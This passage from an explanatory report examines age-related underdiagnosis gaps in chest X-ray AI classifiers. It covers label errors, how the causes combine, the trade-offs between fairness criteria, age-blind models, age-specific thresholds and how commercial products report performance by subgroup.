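Naming the age does not isolate a cause either. CheXzero's score depends on the direction from one sentence's vector to the other's, and adding an age changes that direction, so each age group in effect gets its own classifier. This can change how the model ranks patients within a group and how many score above a shared threshold. The mixed results still show that part of the bias depends on the wording of the question, not only on the image's representation.

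### Replacing the labels

In the 2025 conference abstract *Foundation Models Fail to Close Fairness Gaps in Medical AI*, Khosravi, Khosravi and colleagues changed the labels. They used 243,331 frontal images from MIMIC-CXR and four types of model: a conventional supervised network and three classifiers built on foundation models. They trained each type once with labels from the rule-based CheXpert labeller and once with labels that a large language model extracted from the radiology reports.

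With the language model's labels, the underdiagnosis gap for the No Finding label between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 was 35% to 46% smaller. Race gaps fell by 18% to 24% in the three models with reported figures, and sex gaps fell by an average of 26%.

This result is hard to interpret because the researchers do not say which labels they used for testing. They credit the improvement to fewer errors in the "ground truth annotations", which could mean the training labels, the test labels or both. If the test labels stayed the same, better training labels made the models fairer, but if the test labels changed too, part of the reduction may come from how errors were counted rather than from the models.

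Changing the test labels alone could reduce the gap by this much. In the earlier noise example, the labeller wrongly marked 2% of healthy patients as ill. Halving that error rate would cut the measured gap from 24 points to 14, or by 42%. But the example assumed that only 5% of young patients were ill. According to the MIMIC-CXR labels, about 37% of images from young adults show some finding, and at that prevalence the same correction would remove only about one point.

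The abstract's text gives no absolute age gaps. If the starting gap was close to the 20 points that Yang and colleagues measured among women in MIMIC-CXR, a reduction of 35% to 46% would be 7 to 9 points. Either the CheXpert labeller wrongly marks far more than 2% of healthy patients as ill, or some of the improvement came from training. Correcting the opposite error, where ill patients are labelled No Finding, could widen or narrow the measured gap.

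That opposite error could also lead a model to miss disease in the young, even though No Finding labels are least reliable in the old. In MIMIC-CXR, the label applies to 63% of images from patients aged 18 to 40 and 23% of those from patients over 80. Suppose that 70% of these labels are correct for the young and only 50% for the old, and that every patient with another label is ill. In 1,000 images from each group, 189 of the 559 ill young patients (34%) would be labelled healthy, compared with 115 of the 885 ill old patients (13%). A model that can recognise age would learn from these labels to underestimate how common illness is in the young.

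In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) avoided the uncertainty about test labels by altering only the training labels in their relabelling experiment, described earlier. Any change in measured accuracy therefore had to come from the models.

The same experiment suggests that faulty labels can make models encode more about patient characteristics. Jones and colleagues probed the trained models for each patient's group. Models trained on the altered labels encoded more group information where the images contained more of it, but there was no significant relationship for models trained on the original labels. The comparison covers only 11 combinations of dataset and characteristic, so the lack of a significant relationship is weak evidence that there was none.

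Labels can also affect the result when researchers use them to choose the threshold. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, researchers altered the mammogram labels of one of three groups that a model could not tell apart. When they chose the threshold with correct labels, the model caught 91% of positive cases in that group, almost the same as before. With the altered labels, it caught only 83%, and it did equally badly in the other two groups. A repeat of the study by Khosravi and colleagues would therefore need to keep the labels fixed both for choosing thresholds and for testing.

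### How the causes combine

The experiments by Brown and colleagues suggest that the gap depends on both how prevalence varies with age and how well the model encodes age. When disease is more common at some ages, a model that encodes age can use it to predict disease. Networks that encoded age well had almost no disparity when age did not predict effusion, and when it did, weakening the encoding reduced the disparity. Younger patients get lower scores when the model relies on age this way, so using the same threshold for all ages misses cases among them.

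A difference in disease prevalence between age groups can also make networks encode more information about age. Without any extra training on age, networks trained on the biased data had an average age error of 9.2 years, compared with 11.8 years for those trained on the original data. Age helped predict effusion in the biased data, so the networks apparently learned to extract more information about age from the images.

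Label errors in the training data can change the age gap by teaching the model that disease is less common in young patients than it is, and label errors in the test data can distort the measurement of the gap.

In the prevalence example, the gap also narrows when the disease is easier to see. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) offers some support. The researchers generated 565,154 synthetic radiographs, balanced by sex and race, and trained a network on them before training it on real MIMIC-CXR images. They kept each synthetic patient's age within five years of the original, so the link between age and disease was largely unchanged.

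Average AUROC on MIMIC-CXR nevertheless rose from 0.772 to 0.798, and the underdiagnosis gap between the best- and worst-served combinations of sex and age fell from 61 to 52 points. In the two-bell-curve model, that rise in AUROC would bring the cut-offs for young and old about 11% closer together, so better detection could explain much of the reduction in the gap. Balancing by sex and race may also have helped. The confidence intervals for the two gaps overlap slightly.

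### Why the percentages cannot be added

The reductions from changing each cause separately need not add up to 100%, so they can't be treated as each cause's share of the age gap. In the prevalence example, hiding age from the classifier removes the whole 38-point gap, and so does making prevalence equal and retraining the classifier. Either change is enough because the gap occurs only when both causes are present.

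Smaller changes overlap in the same way:

| Change to the prevalence example | Gap | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 points | – |
| The image reveals the age group with 90% certainty | 23 points | 40% |
| Prevalence in the young rises from 10% to 25% | 17 points | 56% |
| Both | 11 points | 72% |

The separate reductions in the age gap add up to 96%, but making both changes together reduces the gap by only 72%. Kim and colleagues found a similar overlap in real data, though they measured accuracy, not the age gap. Removing age, heart failure and atrial fibrillation together lowered AUROC by about 44% less than the sum of the three separate losses, because the representations of these characteristics partly overlap.

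The percentage reduction also depends on the model and on how the gap is measured. In BiomedCLIP, Askari and Golnari's erasure reduced the gap between patients under 40 and those aged 60 to 80 by 68%, and the gap between patients under 40 and those aged 80 or over by 90%. In RAD-DINO, it reduced the first gap by only 26%. Brown and colleagues measured a slope for effusion in the NIH data, while Khosravi and colleagues measured a difference in No Finding errors in MIMIC-CXR, so their percentages describe reductions in different quantities, from different starting points.

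To measure how the causes combine, researchers would have to change them all in one study. They could train the same model with original or corrected labels, with natural or age-balanced data, and with or without erasing age. They would test all eight combinations on the same radiologist-checked images, using the same rule to choose thresholds. The results would show, for example, whether correcting the labels still narrows the gap once the training data no longer link age to disease.

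## Whether error rates should be equal across ages, and how that could be done

Researchers would still disagree about whether to close the age gap even if they knew exactly what causes it. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues think developers should aim for equal underdiagnosis rates, even where disease is rarer in one group. A low rate of disease among 25-year-olds does not help a sick 25-year-old whom the software clears.

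The opposing view is that age is a real cause of disease, so a good reader should take it into account. In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model that predicts patients' outcomes from brain scans. They argue that because age is a known risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, the model should use signs of ageing to get its probabilities right. Doctors likewise consider a patient's risk factors along with the scan.

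### Why equal error rates and equally reliable results conflict

A patient who receives a clear result may care less about the miss rate than about the chance of being ill anyway, which is the false discovery rate for No Finding. When illness is more common at some ages than others, an imperfect classifier cannot equalise both rates across ages.

Suppose a classifier misses 20% of ill patients and wrongly flags 20% of healthy ones at every age. The table applies these rates to MIMIC-CXR, where 37% of young adults and 77% of people over 80 are ill.

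| Per 1,000 patients | Aged 18 to 40 | Over 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 370 | 770 |
| Ill, but cleared | 74 | 154 |
| Healthy and cleared | 504 | 184 |
| Share of cleared patients who are ill | 13% | 46% |

The error rates are identical for young and old patients, but a clear result is wrong for 13% of the young patients who receive one and 46% of the old. For a clear result to be equally reliable in both groups, with false alarms unchanged, the classifier could miss only 27 of the 770 old patients who are ill. Its miss rates would then be 20% for the young and 3.5% for the old.

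Bayes' rule shows why:

odds that a cleared patient is ill = odds of illness in the age group × miss rate / (1 − false-positive rate)

If both error rates are the same at every age, the last part of the formula is too, so the odds of illness among patients with clear results differ between age groups by the same factor as the odds among all patients. Two groups can have equal odds after a clear result only if illness is equally common in both or the classifier misses no sick patients.

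The 2021 results show this conflict in real data. The classifier mostly disadvantages young patients when judged by underdiagnosis and old patients when judged by the false discovery rate.

Closing the age gap in miss rates can widen the age gap in the share of cleared patients who are ill. In the earlier example, where 10% of young and 50% of old patients had the finding, giving the young the same cut-off as the old would equalise the miss rates at 16%. But the share of cleared patients who are ill would fall from 6% to 2% among the young and stay at 16% among the old, widening that gap from 10 to 14 percentage points.

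Equal miss rates also require the hospital to weigh errors differently by age. In the same example, the classifier would flag young patients once their chance of having the finding reached 10%, but old patients only at 50%. A threshold of 50% makes sense if a miss is as bad as a false alarm, and a threshold of 10% if a miss is nine times as bad. A hospital might have a medical reason to treat misses in the young as worse, for example if early treatment helps them more, but wanting equal miss rates is not such a reason.

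A hospital that considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, whatever the patient's age, could use the 10% threshold for everyone. The miss rates would be 16% for young patients and 2% for old patients, a gap of 14 points instead of 38. However, the classifier would wrongly flag 54% of healthy old patients.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

Jones, Castro and colleagues sort the causes of dataset bias into three kinds: groups may differ in how common a disease is, how it looks on the image, or how people label it. Each difference can be "fair", meaning a model should use it, or "unfair". As a rough test, they imagine using the model in an unbiased setting and ask whether the difference would still be there.

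| Difference between groups | Their example | Remedy they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, fair | Alzheimer's disease is more common in old people | Train as usual; consider giving the model the patient's age |
| Prevalence, unfair | Some racial groups have less access to skin clinics | Collect more data, rebalance it, or remove group information |
| Appearance, fair | Breast cancer looks different in men and women | Train as usual; consider giving the model the patient's sex |
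| Appearance, unfair | Some regions refer patients for ultrasound later | Collect better data; no general fix is known |
| Labelling, unfair | Software reads reports in one language less well | Relabel the data consistently |

The data alone cannot show which row applies, because a fair and an unfair cause can produce identical datasets. Jones and colleagues therefore say that developers need medical and ethical knowledge to choose a remedy.

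The first row seems right for the age gap in pleural effusion, because effusions will be more common in old people almost wherever the software is used. The NIH data could be an exception, because the link between age and disease there may partly reflect which illnesses the hospital's researchers were studying. If so, rebalancing the training data by age and disease could be right for a model trained on NIH images but wrong for one trained at a general hospital.

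If faulty labels cause the gap, rebalancing will not correct them, and lowering the threshold for younger patients could mainly add false alarms, as in the earlier labelling example.

The scheme has a weakness when prevalence really differs between groups. For fair differences, Jones and colleagues recommend checking models with measures such as equal opportunity, which requires the same sensitivity in every group. But the classifier in the prevalence example would fail this check because its sensitivity differed by 38 points between groups, even though its probabilities were all correct and it did what they recommend. A perfect classifier would pass, and they define a fair model as one that classifies perfectly once the unfair differences are gone. For imperfect classifiers, the scheme helps developers decide what information a model should use, but not whether its miss rates should be equal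 across groups.

### Models made blind to age

Some developers try to remove age from the model's representation. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) argue in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* that this is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness.

If nobody could tell a patient's age group from the representation, the model would have to flag the same share of patients in every group. Petersen and colleagues cite a proof by Zhao and Gordon that the error rates of two such groups must add up to at least the difference in prevalence. With 37% of young and 77% of old patients ill, the two error rates would total at least 40 percentage points. If the model flagged 57% of each group, it would wrongly flag at least 20% of young patients and miss disease in at least 20% of old patients, however clear the images were. Petersen and colleagues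 accept that flagging equal shares may be desirable when hospitals ration a scarce resource or prioritise patients, but usually not in diagnosis.

A milder version hides age only among patients with the same disease status, so that the model represents ill patients similarly whatever their age, and does the same for healthy patients. This allows for differences in prevalence and makes the error rates equal. But the scores then can't be correct probabilities at every age, and the model may have to discard information about real differences between patients. If effusions were usually smaller in young people, it would have to represent a small effusion in a young patient the same way as a large one in an old patient.

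Petersen and colleagues point out that hospitals can equalise error rates without hiding age from the model's internal representation, and that a representation that hides age in one dataset may reveal it in another. Forcing equal error rates during training can cause "levelling down", where the gap narrows because the model gets worse for the group it worked best for.

These objections are weaker against methods that remove only some of the age information. Yang and colleagues' 2024 results from other hospitals suggest that some loss of accuracy at the hospital where a model was trained may be worth accepting if the link between age and disease is likely to change.

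The 2026 method by Sun and colleagues is a useful test because its design addresses some of the criticism. It trains a representation of disease to be unrelated to a second representation of age, sex and ethnicity, and does this separately for ill and healthy patients, as in the milder version. It also learns three typical patterns for ill patients and three for healthy ones, then mainly pulls together the representations of patients with similar patterns. This is meant to preserve differences between patients who share a label.

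The researchers compared it with other methods on four CheXpert labels and eight patient groups. The gap in the table is their equalised-odds gap, which reflects differences in both miss rates and false-positive rates. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

| Method | Equalised-odds gap | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 15.4 points | 0.838 | 76.4% |
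| Sun and colleagues' method | 10.9 | 0.834 | 75.5% |
| GroupDRO | 12.4 | 0.821 | 75.0% |
| DANN | 15.7 | 0.818 | 74.1% |
| FairAdaBN | 14.1 | 0.820 | 74.7% |
| FairREAD | 19.4 | 0.821 | 74.1% |

The new method narrowed the gap by almost a third with little loss of accuracy, but the network still encoded age. A probe identified the age group correctly 69.4% of the time, compared with 72.3% after standard training. The result therefore supports Petersen and colleagues' claim that a model can become fairer without losing its age information. It can't show how much accuracy would be lost by removing that information completely.

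Their other concerns remain open. Sun and colleagues do not report whether the scores are correct probabilities in each group, or how large the gap is for age alone. Balanced accuracy fell by about one point, so part of the improvement may come from levelling down, meaning worse performance in the groups that had done better.

FairAdaBN and FairREAD both use the patient's demographic group to make predictions. One had a slightly smaller gap than standard training, and the other had a clearly larger one. Giving a model the patient's age, as Jones and colleagues suggest for fair differences, may therefore improve its probabilities but still widen the gap in miss rates.

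### Separate thresholds by age

Thresholds are easier to change than models. A hospital could set a separate threshold for each age group so that the classifier misses the same share of ill patients in every group, say 10%. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues raise several objections to group thresholds, particularly for race and combinations of groups.

Two of the objections mostly do not apply to age. Race is partly a social construct, and people may report it inconsistently, whereas hospitals record dates of birth. The number of thresholds also grows quickly when developers combine characteristics. Combining five age groups, two sexes and six racial groups would require 60 thresholds for each finding, but age alone would require five. The software would need the patient's age, which a hospital can normally supply from the medical record.

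Small samples are still a serious problem. Suppose a hospital has nine young patients with a finding and sets the threshold just below their second-lowest score, so that the classifier misses one of the nine. Among new young patients, the true miss rate could be anywhere from 3% to 48%. Many of the PadChest findings may not have much more than nine young cases.

The objection about unequal ranking applies to age more than to race or sex, since Lotfinia and colleagues found significant differences in AUROC between age groups in about half of their models. Separate thresholds for each age group can equalise the miss rate or the false-positive rate, but can equalise both only where the groups' ROC curves (sensitivity plotted against the false-positive rate) cross. In the two-bell-curve model, suppose the curves for ill and healthy patients are 2 standard deviations apart in the young and 1.5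 apart in the old. Thresholds that miss 10% of ill patients in each group would wrongly flag 24% of healthy young patients and 41% of healthy old ones.

To match both rates in such a case, the developers would have to randomize some of the classifier's answers for the group whose cases it ranks more accurately. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues doubt that it is ethical to worsen one group's results to achieve equality. They add that nobody should expect the same AUROC in every group in medicine, because the difficulty of the task often varies, for example with age.

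Because age is continuous, setting a separate threshold for each age group creates a sudden change at the boundary between groups. If the threshold were 10% up to age 40 and 50% afterwards, a patient with a 30% chance of disease would be flagged the day before her 41st birthday and cleared the day after. A threshold that changed gradually with age would avoid this. Developers could estimate, for each age, the score that 90% of ill patients exceed, and fit a smooth curve through these values. The curve would also use data from patients of neighbouring ages, which helps when samples are small, but it would still be uncertain at ages with few cases.

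Age-specific thresholds are therefore more practical than thresholds by race, but they suit common findings with reliable labels better than rare ones. A hospital would need to set them using data from its own patients, since corrections made elsewhere may not work there. It would also have to decide how many extra false alarms to accept among young patients, the same decision it faces when lowering the threshold for everyone.

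### What is known about products in use

Hospitals usually cannot tell from studies of a commercial product whether it has an age gap. In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) reviewed 545 studies of 252 radiology products. Only 67 studies gave results by age group, and 27 of those did not say how many patients were in each group. Of the 79 studies of chest radiograph products, 24 gave results by age, sex or race. The researchers found no evidence that newer studies were more likely to report such results.

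An overall figure can hide a very large gap. Walston and colleagues use a formula for the worst case:

lowest possible sensitivity in a group = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / group's share of patients

For sensitivity, a group's share should strictly be its share of the patients who have the disease. Across 27 studies, the chest radiograph product Lunit INSIGHT CXR had an average sensitivity of 84%. A product with that sensitivity could miss every case in a group that made up less than 16% of cases, and young adults might make up less than that for many findings. The overall figure allows this possibility, but it is not an estimate of how Lunit's product performs in any group.

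Reporting more results by age would help only if the studies were large enough. For tuberculosis, Walston and colleagues calculate that comparing two groups requires about 139 patients with the disease in each, assuming a sensitivity of around 90% and a difference of 10 points. Each group would then need about 1,400 patients in total if 10% have tuberculosis, or about 7,000 if 2% do. Of 21 tuberculosis datasets, 14 may be too small even to compare men and women.

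In *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues (2026) found that none of the package inserts for the 20 AI radiology products Japan had approved by the end of 2024 gave performance by age. Six of the products were for chest radiographs, and the inserts for two of those six gave performance by the make of the X-ray equipment.

There is even less evidence on patient outcomes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by December 5, 2025. Only three had studies that measured outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions. Without such studies, nobody can say how much an age gap harms patients.

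Regulatory approval does not guarantee equal performance either. According to Walston and colleagues, FDA approval or a European CE mark indicates that a product performs appropriately for its intended use, not that it is safe and unbiased for particular groups. Makers also do not have to publish the evidence they submit. Walston and colleagues say that regulators lack the data to write rules, and that the data stay incomplete because no rules require complete data.

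Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues proposed in 2021 that regulators check for unequal underdiagnosis before approving such software, especially for triage. A pass mark would be hard to set. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists offer roadmap for measuring and addressing AI bias* reports that a group of radiologists wants imaging datasets to include patients' ages as standard practice, but sees no consensus on how large a difference counts as significant bias. Regulators would also have to choose which measure to limit, since a product could meet a strict limit on differences in miss rates but fail one on differences in how often an all-clear is correct.
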